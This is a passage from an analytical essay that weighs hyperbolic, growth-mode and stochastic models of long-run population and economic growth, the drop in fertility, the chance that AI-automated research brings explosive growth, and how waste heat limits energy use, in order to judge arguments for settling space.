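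In the third stage the equation keeps its form, but the constants change abruptly. The best fit from 1700 to 2000 has a growth time of 593 years and a singularity in 2030. This curve crosses the previous stage's curve in 1693, when the number of people added each year roughly quadruples. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, using a different model in which history passes through a series of improbable steps. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though Naudé has to assume six steps.

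Yakovenko's plot of 1/N makes the third stage easy to see. A hyperbola turns into a straight line sloping down to zero, and the points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line. After 2000 they bend away from it. To describe the bend, he borrows a formula that physicists use for curves that approach each other and then veer apart:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

with C equal to 263 billion. Far from 2030 the 32 makes almost no difference, and N follows the old hyperbola. In 2030 the square root reaches its smallest value, 32, and the population peaks at 8.23 billion. By 2062 it has fallen to 5.8 billion. Yakovenko's explanation is that the hyperbola's growth time shrinks by a year every year, and must stop shrinking when it is about as long as a human life.

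The peak date is the least convincing part. The formula is symmetrical about the old singularity, so the population has to peak in 2030 whatever value is used in place of 32. Rounding off the singularity differently would give another date. The physicist Sergei Kapitza, for example, proposed a formula in which the annual increase peaks at the singularity and the population then levels off. Yakovenko rejects that formula because the annual increase peaked decades before 2030.

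His own formula now has a similar problem. It implies that the population should be growing by only about 30 million a year in 2026, less than half the real increase. If the world has added 70 million people a year since mid-2023, the population passed his maximum of 8.23 billion in late 2025. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion. Yakovenko anticipated this objection, arguing that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. That's fair, but if the delay were half a century, the formula would have been right about little more than the existence of a peak.

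### A logistic curve after 1960?

The logistic law fits the past sixty years much better than the previous 12,000. The ecologist Bradshaw (2026) reports that growth was faster when the population was larger for at least a few hundred years, until this relationship broke down in the 1950s. A new phase had begun by 1962.

If the population follows a logistic curve, its growth rate falls in a straight line as the population rises. The rate peaked at about 2.1 per cent in 1968, when there were some 3.6 billion people, and had halved by 2019, when there were about 7.7 billion. Extending the line through these two points gives a rough estimate that growth would stop at just under 12 billion.

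Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast. The ceiling, K, also isn't necessarily a carrying capacity. If growth stops because parents want two children, K is only the population at which it stops, and better crops or more land would not raise it.

### Hanson's growth modes

Population became a poorer measure of what people can do once incomes began to rise, so some researchers model world product instead. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) uses estimates of world product that go back two million years, though for most of that time they follow population.

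Hanson's idea is that world product grows exponentially for a long time, until a faster-growing sector becomes large enough to set the pace for everything else. Each such period is a growth mode. His preferred model, which he revised in 2000, has three of them:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE | 8.9 doublings (480-fold) |
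| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 7.6 doublings (190-fold) |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 doublings (590-fold) |

The date of 2020 for industry looks odd, but it comes from the way Hanson joins the modes, using a constant that sets how sudden or gradual each changeover is. The fitted change from hunting to farming is sudden, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. Because farming and industry helped each other, the change between them is so gradual that the world economy was still in the middle of it when Hanson wrote, doubling about every 15 years.

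Hanson's growth-mode model misses the data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison gives Hanson's model an advantage because it has eight adjustable constants, while a simple hyperbola has two.

He then asked how fast another mode would grow. The doubling time shrank about 240-fold from hunting to farming and about 150-fold from farming to industry. As a third example, he compared hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains before humans existed, which doubled in size every 34 million years, and got a factor of about 160. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by these factors gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

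Three cases, one of which concerns brains, can't support much precision, although Hanson called the estimate "remarkably precise". The timing is even vaguer. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A version with four modes gives dates from 1963 to 2162.

Growth since 2000 is a small test of the model. Under the model, growth should have sped up towards a doubling every 6.3 years as the changeover to industry was completed. World product instead took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. A new mode could still arrive, but the model has done poorly on the present one.

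### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took up the same question in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Ordinary curves leave out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and Roodman wanted a model in which such shocks could change the course of later growth. He used stochastic calculus, which adds randomness to ordinary calculus and which financial economists use to price options.

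His data run from 10,000 BCE, when world product was $1.6 billion (4 million people at $400 each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. Leaving the shocks aside, the core of the model is close to

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is world product and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, it is hyperbolic. For any B above 0, the steps that solved the hyperbola work again with y^(−B) in place of 1/N: it falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero and y becomes infinite. Roodman's estimate of B is about 0.55, so each doubling of world product raises its growth rate by nearly half.

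Roodman ran the model 10,000 times, starting from 10,000 BCE. In some simulated histories growth exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side, and the model puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but the model, though a better description of the past, still "predicts an impossible future".

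He also tested the model by fitting it only to data up to a given date and measuring how unusual the next figure was. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated histories that started in 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than in most simulated histories. If the model were right, high and low figures would be scattered at random, so this clustering is evidence against it. The nineteenth century looks like a real break in the pattern, and the recent slowdown may be another.

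### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Roodman and Hanson therefore disagree about whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped when people began to farm and again when they industrialised. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that the early data are too poor to tell. He ran a regression on the population series up to 1700 to see whether the growth rate rose with population. The estimated exponent was between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. He puts little weight on this result because the figures behind it are mostly guesses.

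The HYDE estimates imply that population grew by an average of 0.040 per cent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.055 per cent a year from then until 1700. Von Foerster's hyperbola implies that the rate rose sixfold between the two periods. Even the small increase in the HYDE estimates is doubtful, because the two rates are practically the same if there were 1 million people in 10,000 BCE, the lowest published estimate.

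Garfinkel also gives a reason to expect jumps. Foragers who keep moving can't build up fields and herds, and farming societies had neither fossil fuels nor organised research, so it would be surprising if one equation with constant terms covered all three ways of life. He leans towards the view that growth within each era was irregular but stayed below a rough maximum rate.

Roodman concedes that episodic growth is quite plausible, and that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to an argument in words. But he thinks Garfinkel tested the wrong claim. Evidence against an exponent of exactly 1 counts against the simple hyperbola, but any exponent above zero still leads to a singularity, and Garfinkel's range includes such exponents. Roodman also complains that people who favour a few jumps seldom say how large and how random the errors in their model should be. Without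 that, any curve can be said to fit, because any mismatch can be called error.

His best reply is that a history of jumps doesn't imply a calmer future. Hanson assumed jumps and still forecast a doubling time of weeks. Holden Karnofsky agrees in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. He considers smooth acceleration a reasonable but uncertain reading of the past, and would still expect a good chance of explosive growth this century if that reading proved wrong. He admits, though, that there is little guarantee that growth modes follow a regular pattern.

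Garfinkel has the stronger case about the shape of past growth. Yakovenko re-examined a hyperbola and found a break at about 1700, and Roodman's own test found one in the nineteenth century. But a few jumps are a much weaker guide to the future than a smooth curve, which would at least give a date. Two jumps thousands of years apart show that growth can speed up a great deal, but they give little indication of whether it will do so again in the next century or the next ten thousand years.

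### What each curve means for settling space

Unlimited growth would best support the pressure version, and a hyperbola would fill the Earth sooner than an exponential. But no real quantity becomes infinite, so a curve with a singularity can only be right until something interrupts the growth, and the equation doesn't show what that will be. People might expand into space, run into a physical ceiling or have fewer children. In the one case where the date of the singularity has already passed, people had fewer children rather than expanding into space.

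A new and faster growth mode would help the capability version most. In the later version of his paper, which Karnofsky quotes, Hanson considers a "slow" next mode that doubles world product every two years. Twenty doublings would take 40 years and make the economy a million times larger, which would make almost any space programme affordable. Hanson expects growth to reach fundamental limits within a few decades after that. The human population can't grow nearly so fast, so this growth wouldn't crowd the Earth with people, but it might create a shortage of energy or materials.

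If population levels off, or peaks and declines, population pressure no longer gives humans a reason to settle space. The argument from growing capability is unaffected, because output follows a different curve. Between 2000 and 2019 world product doubled while population grew by about a quarter, so output per person rose by some 60 per cent. Whether that can continue depends on whether ideas and investment keep raising output once population stops growing.

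## What caused the growth, and whether the causes will last

Extending the growth curve into the future assumes that its causes will continue. Economists usually explain the long acceleration as a feedback loop in which better technology feeds more people, and more people invent more technology. This loop explains much of the growth of the past 12,000 years. But over the past two centuries, first in the richest countries and then almost everywhere, better technology has stopped leading to more children.

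### How people and ideas feed each other

The economist Kremer turned the loop into a short model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The model relies on what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. One farmer can use the plough without keeping it from another, and inventing it takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a million will use it. So if everyone has the same chance of a good idea, twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

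The model takes five steps:

1. Output is Y = A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α is a number below 1. The amount of land never changes, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Income per person is Y/p, which equals A/p^(1−α).
2. Above some level of income, y*, the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. It therefore settles where A/p^(1−α) = y*, which gives p = (A/y*)^(1/(1−α)).
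3. This means that better technology makes people more numerous but not richer. The population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.
4. Each person adds to technology at a rate g, so technology grows at the rate g·p.
5. Combining steps 3 and 4, the population grows at the rate g·p/(1−α).

The growth rate is proportional to the population. This is the hyperbolic law, with the constant C equal to (1−α)/g. Von Foerster had explained his curve with little more than a loose story about coalitions, but Kremer derived it from two assumptions that can be checked separately.

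The model doesn't imply that the most populous countries should be the richest, because ideas cross borders. Belgium can be rich despite being small because it can use inventions from everywhere. China and India are harder to explain, since they had enormous populations but for a long time produced little modern research. Kremer answers that poor people may have less chance to invent. A larger population would then slow invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of their income, which seems unlikely.

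The economist Ester Boserup had proposed a different link, in which crowding forces people to adopt new techniques. Kremer objects that people would then have tried less hard to invent as they got richer, whereas incomes and invention rose together. That objection is good for the past 250 years but weaker for earlier millennia, when incomes barely changed.

### Four regions cut off by the sea

World population and technology rose together for thousands of years, so we can't tell from that alone which caused which. Kremer therefore compared regions that had been separated since the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas, drowned the land bridges, and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have had more advanced technology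 when European ships reconnected them.

In 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, with their farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, as did the Tasmanians, who lacked several mainland tools, including boomerangs and spear-throwers. If land area made no difference, the chance of the four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24. Kremer also counts Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania whose people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, and this lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

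Kremer also tried to predict how densely people lived in each region. His model starts every region at 32.5 square kilometres per person, the world average for 10,000 BCE, and lowers this figure each year by an amount proportional to the region's land area. Over 11,500 years, the figure falls by 32.3 in the Old World, leaving 0.2. It falls by only 14.8 in the Americas, which have less than half as much land, by 3 in Australia, and by almost nothing in Tasmania.

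| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model gets the order right, and it correctly implies that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change. Its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the real one. Kremer can raise that figure to about 0.2 by starting with 10 million people instead of 4 million and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, but he made both changes after seeing the real figure.

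Widdowson points out a worse problem. With Kremer's numbers, the model would have predicted infinitely many people by 1500 if the Old World had 84.5 million square kilometres of land instead of its actual 84.0 million. The fit also needs a value of g/(1−α) six times the one implied by von Foerster's curve for the whole world, and the same loop can't easily have run at both speeds.

The ranking is more robust, but it could have another cause. A larger land mass is more likely to contain wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, and Eurasia had most of them. Area would then matter even if the number of inventors didn't. Kremer's other examples don't settle the question either. Britain fell behind after the sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BCE, and immigrants brought farming about 1,500 years later. This shows that contact matters, but almost any theory of technology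 would predict that.

### Does the size of a territory limit its technology?

In Kremer's model, a small island develops slowly but never stops, so Tasmania would eventually have built a space programme. Widdowson thinks this is absurd and proposes a model in which a territory's size limits how far it can develop. This matters for space settlement because Earth is also an isolated territory.

The argument goes like this:

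1. Technology determines how many people can live on each square kilometre, so population equals technology times area (N = T·A, leaving out constants).
2. A technology also needs a minimum number of people to keep it going. Widdowson imagines Steve Jobs parachuting into an isolated Amazonian village of 100 people. Jobs could not make an iPhone there, because the phone depends on miners, chip factories, network engineers and about a billion customers, all working at the same time.
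3. Suppose that this minimum population is proportional to T^a. If a is greater than 1, each advance in technology raises the number of people needed faster than the number the land can feed. With Widdowson's value of 11/6, doubling the level of technology requires about 3.6 times as many people but supports only twice as many.
4. Technology therefore stops advancing when the people it needs equal the people it feeds. At that point the population is proportional to A^(a/(a−1)), which is A^2.2 if a is 11/6. A territory twice as large ends up with 4.6 times as many people.

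On this reading, Aboriginal Australia had finished developing. People got new ideas and experimented with cultivation, but the population was too small to sustain anything more elaborate. Tasmania was smaller, so its people had to give up some of the technology they had brought with them. Widdowson treats the slowdown in world population growth as the same process on a larger scale. If there is a limit to how far development on Earth can go, people will settle space only if the technology for it is within that limit, and Widdowson thinks it is, but only just.

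To test the formula, Widdowson plots the population ceilings of Tasmania, Australia and the whole Earth against their habitable areas. On logarithmic scales, the three points lie almost exactly on a straight line with a slope of 2.2. The way Widdowson chose the numbers makes this fit less impressive.

Total land areas do not give a straight line, since the slope is about 1.1 from Tasmania to Australia and 3.7 from Australia to the world. Widdowson gets a straight line only by counting all of Tasmania, 10 per cent of Australia and 70 per cent of the world's land as habitable. The 10 per cent figure comes from a property company's website, and Widdowson admits that its origin is unclear.

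The populations are just as uncertain. Widdowson uses 1,200 people for Tasmania, the bottom of Kremer's range. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) gives about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, and colonists in the 1830s guessed between 2,000 and 20,000. For Australia, Widdowson uses 200,000, while *Aboriginal Population Reconstructions*, from Australia: The Land Where Time Began, gives a rough estimate of about 1 million. Changing only the Australian figure bends the line sharply, but also raising Tasmania's to 4,000 brings the points back to a rough line with a slope near 2. So better figures don't refute the formula, but three points this uncertain can hardly confirm it.

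The data point for the Earth is a 2017 projection of 11.2 billion people in 2100, which Widdowson takes to be where the population will level off. Demographers now expect a lower peak and then a fall.

Widdowson also tries to derive the exponent 11/6 from theory, in three stages:

- A region's output per unit of area must cover its costs of transport and communication, which grow with the region's diameter. For regions with equal populations, this makes area proportional to T^(2/3).
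- The number of primary workers, mostly farmers, grows as the square root of T·A. Figures on the world's farm workers from 1900 to 1970 agree with this reasonably well.
- Each primary worker supports a number of people proportional to T, which makes the supporting population proportional to T^(5/6) × T, or T^(11/6).

The first stage conflicts with the rest of the model. If population equals technology times area, then among regions with equal populations, those with more technology must have less area, but the first stage implies they have more. Because the derivation needs both statements, it doesn't independently support 11/6.

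### What happened in Tasmania and Australia

The Tasmanian evidence is less clear than either Kremer's or Widdowson's argument requires. The Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, but Kremer notes that they probably also invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, when Widdowson's account implies they should have been losing skills or standing still. The tools that only mainlanders had are ambiguous evidence too. Either the Tasmanians lost them, or the mainlanders got them after the separation, in which case the mainland was still advancing.

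Anthropologists also disagree about whether losing a tool means losing the ability to make it. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians had technology adequate to their way of life, and that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on the risks of their environment than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that neither the models nor the archaeological evidence shows that population size drove changes in cultural complexity. The botanist Beth Gott argued in 2002 that even the common claim that Tasmanians couldn't make fire, which Kremer repeats, rests on thin colonial records.

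The claim that Australia was static looks worse. The same rough reconstruction puts its population at perhaps 250,000 about 10,000 years ago and 1 million when Europeans arrived. That fourfold growth is inconsistent with a fixed ceiling, and it doesn't fit Kremer's model either, which predicts that Australia's density would rise by only a tenth. Williams, Ulm and colleagues (2015) modelled the continent's hunter-gatherer population from radiocarbon dates and found rapid expansion from about 9,000 years ago, a retreat when the climate became harsher, and renewed growth over the past 2,000 years. Climate and changes in how people used the land probably affected population more than either theory allows.

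Still, Widdowson's basic point that complex technology needs many people working at once is plausible, and Kremer's model ignores it. The evidence can't show how high the ceiling is, or that Earth is anywhere near one.

Widdowson's paper also offers a more hopeful reading. World population stagnated from about 500 BCE to 500 CE, which the paper attributes to deserts, mountains and rival empires that kept the Mediterranean and Chinese worlds apart. Growth resumed as the Islamic world linked them. If the present slowdown is similar, it might last a thousand years and then end. But it would be strange for such a barrier to take effect now, when people trade and exchange ideas across the planet more easily than ever.

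The most serious objection to treating Earth as a larger Australia is that population growth is now slowing because people are having fewer children. A population that reaches the limit of its land stops growing because food is short and more people die, but people today are eating better and living longer.

### Why better technology stopped producing more people

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve. Parents keep having as many children as before, so the population grows fast for some decades. Then birth rates fall too, and growth slows or stops.

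Kremer's model can accommodate this. If population takes time to adjust, then as invention speeds up, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and income rises above y*. If richer parents want fewer children, population growth slows. Kremer therefore thinks the loop eventually weakens itself by making people richer.

Another explanation treats education as the main cause of the slowdown. Widdowson describes a model by the macro-historians Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina in which literacy spreads along an S-shaped curve, and population growth falls to zero as nearly all women learn to read. The model reproduces the timing of the slowdown after 1970. Widdowson sees literacy as only the form that the territorial limit takes in an industrial world. The data can be explained without that claim, and birth rates in South Korea and Italy fell far below those of many countries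 that are more crowded.

Newer evidence suggests that neither income nor schooling is the whole explanation. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick studied 236 countries and territories since 1950, according to an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They find that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated in poor and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. In 219 of the places they studied, the local trend is downward, and none is levelling off. They suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. This is only a conjecture, but it fits how widespread the decline is.

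Women worldwide had about 5 children each in 1950 and now have about 2.24, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The IMF expects the rate to fall below 2.1 around 2050. Replacement, the rate that keeps a population steady, is usually put at 2.1, but it is somewhat higher for the whole world because more children die in poor countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think humanity is probably already below replacement in 2026. The population will still grow for some decades because so many young people have yet to have children.

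The United Nations' latest projection, from 2024, is that world population will peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. John Wilmoth, who headed the team, put the chance of a peak this century at about 80 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056. *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 红星新闻, gives the size of that earlier peak as 9.0 billion.

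### What happens after the peak

The world's population can level off after its peak only if birth rates rise back to replacement. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, birth rates everywhere converge to about 1.75 children per woman, and the population falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300. Other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

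Even the top of that range is a problem for the pressure version of the argument. If birth rates stay high, the population in 2300 is only about twice today's, whereas Dyson's calculation required it to grow by a factor of a trillion within 3,000 years.

In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), the economists Geruso and Spears think that low birth rates are likely to persist. They look at how many children women have over their whole lives, because births in a single year can fall when women are only postponing children. Where lifetime birth rates have fallen low, they haven't rebounded. In their book *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Geruso argue that the world is heading for a long population decline, and that we shouldn't expect it to stop by itself at a comfortable number.

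Their evidence covers only a few generations, and three kinds of change could make it a poor guide to the future. The first is that families who have many children may come to make up most of the population. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that because the tendency to have children is partly heritable, each generation contains a larger share of people inclined to large families, so birth rates should eventually recover. The Amish, a Christian farming community in North America, grew from roughly 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in the 2020s, doubling about every twenty years. At that pace, they would exceed today's world population in less than 300 years.

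Groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, are the best reason to doubt a permanent decline, but such a group must keep both its high birth rate and its members as it grows. French-speaking Catholics in Quebec had very large families until about 1960, and within a generation they had small ones. The poorer and less educated women whose high birth rates used to raise the world average are having fewer children too. If the Amish did become most of the world's population, growth might revive the population pressure that could push people into space without adding much to their ability to get there, because Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen and few become engineers.

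Governments could also pay people to have children. Geruso and Spears find that such policies can have large effects on births in a given year without much changing the total number of children women have. Parents mostly seem to have children sooner. But no country has yet paid parents anything close to the full cost of raising a child, so the evidence doesn't show that much larger payments would fail.

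Finally, Widdowson suggests that cloning and artificial wombs could raise birth rates, and claims that the long history of population keeping up with technology shows that "technology will find a way". But population no longer keeps up with technology. An artificial womb would spare women pregnancy, though someone would still have to bring up the child, which is most of the work and expense.

### Fewer people and harder ideas

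A falling population wouldn't matter much to the capability version if a constant number of people could keep technology improving. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) tested this by dividing the rate of progress in various fields by the number of researchers working on it. Computer chips kept doubling in density about every two years, for example, but each doubling came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the economy kept growing only because the country kept adding researchers.

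These measurements are rough, since it's hard to say who counts as a researcher or how much of growth comes from research. But the fall is so large, and appears in so many fields, that measurement error probably doesn't explain it. The fall may also have begun long ago. Widdowson fits hyperbolas to population data up to successive dates and finds that those ending earlier are steeper, which implies that people invented more per head in 2000 BCE than later. Kremer suggests that in a larger population more people duplicate one another's discoveries.

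Kremer considers a more general version of his model, proposed by Jones, in which each advance can make the next one harder. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy imply that when technology improves by 1 per cent, research becomes about 3 per cent less productive. With that value in the model and α kept at two-thirds, the growth rate no longer rises with population. So if ideas had always become harder to find this quickly, the loop might never have produced the acceleration it is supposed to explain. A smaller role for land would restore some of the acceleration, but the model that best fits the past may not apply today.

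In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones worked out what a shrinking population would do to growth. In ordinary growth models, a constant population can keep finding new ideas forever, even if each one takes longer. If the population keeps shrinking, it will only ever find a finite number of ideas. Living standards level off while the population dwindles, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet".

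Suppose technology now improves by 1 per cent a year and the population shrinks for ever by 0.43 per cent a year, its average rate of decline between 2100 and 2300 in KC's central scenario. In Kremer's simple model, technology's growth rate falls in proportion to population. All future growth then adds 0.01/0.0043, or about 2.3, to the natural logarithm of technology, so technology levels off at about ten times its present level. If ideas also get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, it levels off at about twice its present level.

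A doubling might or might not be enough to settle space. It would be small compared with the growth of the past 12,000 years. It would also put a time limit on the capability version, because a world that hadn't found a cheap way off Earth before it ran out of new ideas would be unlikely to find one later.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the number of researchers falls along with the population. Only a tiny fraction of people do research, and many who could do it never get the education. A world of 4 billion people could have more researchers than today's 8 billion. But the share of people who do research can't rise above 100 per cent, so raising it would delay the end of growth but not prevent it, unless something other than people can produce ideas.

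### Could AI replace the missing inventors?

Several economists think artificial intelligence could make growth accelerate again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which machines do research. Progress in one field speeds up the others, and higher output pays for more research. This would restore the feedback loop Kremer described, in which higher output fed more children, some of whom became inventors. Higher output would now buy more computers to do the research instead. Growth becomes explosive if these effects outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation where software research is fully automated and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors is too, output heads for infinity within six years.

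Critics doubt that many machines can replace a few very good researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a need for people, computing power or data could break the loop of AI improving AI. Davidson and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. The disagreement is largely about how quickly AI learns to do the tasks it can't yet do.

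By late 2026, AI companies were reporting that AI had sped up their own research, which is evidence that the loop has started in software. It isn't yet evidence about rockets or closed life-support systems, where a single test can take years and computing power is seldom the main constraint. If machines start producing ideas in those fields, a falling population would no longer limit what people can afford to build in space.

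## Whether continued growth would require leaving Earth

World population will probably peak this century, so the argument that growth will force people off Earth works only if something other than population outgrows the planet. The best candidate is energy use, which can keep rising while the population shrinks if use per person grows fast enough.

### Four centuries of sunlight

Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), worked out how long energy use could keep growing. Murphy is a physicist at the University of California, San Diego. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts, the output of about a thousand large power stations). Murphy starts from 18 terawatts, while *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives 23. Energy use has typically grown by 2 to 3 per cent a year over the past century. Murphy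 chooses 2.3 per cent because it makes the arithmetic easy: at that rate, energy use grows tenfold every hundred years. The time it takes to reach any target is then

years = 100 × log₁₀(target ÷ present use)

Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times the roughly 20 terawatts people use. If human energy use grew tenfold every century, it would match the absorbed sunlight in about 380 years, because 6,000 is about 10^3.78. Starting from 18 or 23 terawatts instead of 20 changes this by only five or six years.

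Better technology wouldn't delay the limit by much either. An earlier version of the calculation, on Murphy's blog Do the Math, starts from a demand of 12 terawatts and covers all the world's land with solar panels that convert 20 per cent of the light. Demand exceeds the panels' output after 275 years. Panels that converted all the light would add 70 years, and covering the oceans as well would add another 55.

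Murphy doesn't mean this as a forecast. He calls the assumptions deeply flawed and says that growth in energy use has already weakened over the past 50 years. He argues that this growth has to stop within a time that is short compared with the history of civilisation. The economist Noah Smith, who criticised Murphy's views on economics in the blog Noahpinion, accepted the argument about energy and heat.

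### Why the energy source hardly matters

Nuclear fusion would solve the shortage of sunlight, but not the problem of heat. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A moving car, for example, stirs the air, which warms slightly as it slows down. Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If people release more heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

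Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, turned this into a formula for the warming, ΔT. In simplified form it is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/S)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is Earth's present average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), Q is the waste heat released per square metre and S is the sunlight absorbed per square metre, about 240 watts. Q is now only 0.04 watts, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases trap some 2.7 watts, so waste heat is a trivial part of present warming. But if waste heat ever equalled the absorbed sunlight, the formula gives 54 degrees of warming and an average temperature of nearly 70°C. In Murphy's version of the sum, the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

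People would be in trouble long before that. Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 degrees might collapse the world's biodiversity. At about 42 degrees, a "moist greenhouse" could set in, where water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and the planet gradually loses its oceans. They conclude that growth of about 1 per cent a year would end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which they place around 1800 for humans.

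Starting from today's 20 terawatts, their formula gives the following times:

| Growth in energy use | 6 degrees of warming | 42 degrees of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 630 years | 840 years |
| 2.3% a year | 270 years | 365 years |

The model treats the whole planet as a single point and leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, so it probably understates the warming. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with detailed climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions in 2100, it gave 0.36 degrees of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. Errors of this size hardly affect the dates. Releasing only a tenth as much heat for the same energy would delay the warming by just one century at 2.3 per cent growth.

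Solar power is a partial exception, because sunlight warms the Earth whether or not a panel catches it. But a dark panel absorbs light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that, at best, solar power heats the planet about 30 per cent as much as the same amount of fossil or nuclear power, which would postpone the limit by about 50 years at 2.3 per cent growth. Solar power on the ground also can't exceed the sunlight that arrives there. Bringing down extra light with mirrors or satellites would add heat Earth doesn't now receive, so Heppenheimer's plan for space colonists to beam power to Earth would relieve an energy shortage but make the heat problem worse.

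People could also try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight with particles in the atmosphere or a giant shade in space. With growth at 2.3 per cent, even blocking all sunlight would delay 6 degrees of warming by only about 110 years, and crops would need artificial light.

### Space postpones the limit

Heat released far from Earth doesn't warm it. If people moved most of their energy use into space, the next limit would be the Sun's total output, about 380 trillion terawatts. That is 19 trillion times present use, and energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would reach it in about 1,330 years. Expanding from Earth to the whole solar system would make some three billion times as much energy available, but would allow only 950 more years of growth at that rate.

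After that, people would need energy from other stars. The Milky Way has about 100 billion, and if they were all as bright as the Sun, energy use would match their combined output within another 1,100 years. But light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could reach most of those stars in time.

Growth would in fact fail much earlier. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) gives the name "Asimov Limit" to the moment when exponential growth would require a civilisation to expand faster than light. It follows from the same geometry as Tinsley's expanding sphere of colonies:

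1. Suppose a civilisation fills a sphere of radius R and uses all the starlight inside it. Its energy supply is proportional to the sphere's volume, and so to R³.
2. For R³ to grow by a fraction r each year, R must grow by about r/3. The edge therefore has to move outwards by rR/3 a year.
3. At 2.3 per cent, the edge has to move at the speed of light once R is about 130 light-years (3/0.023).

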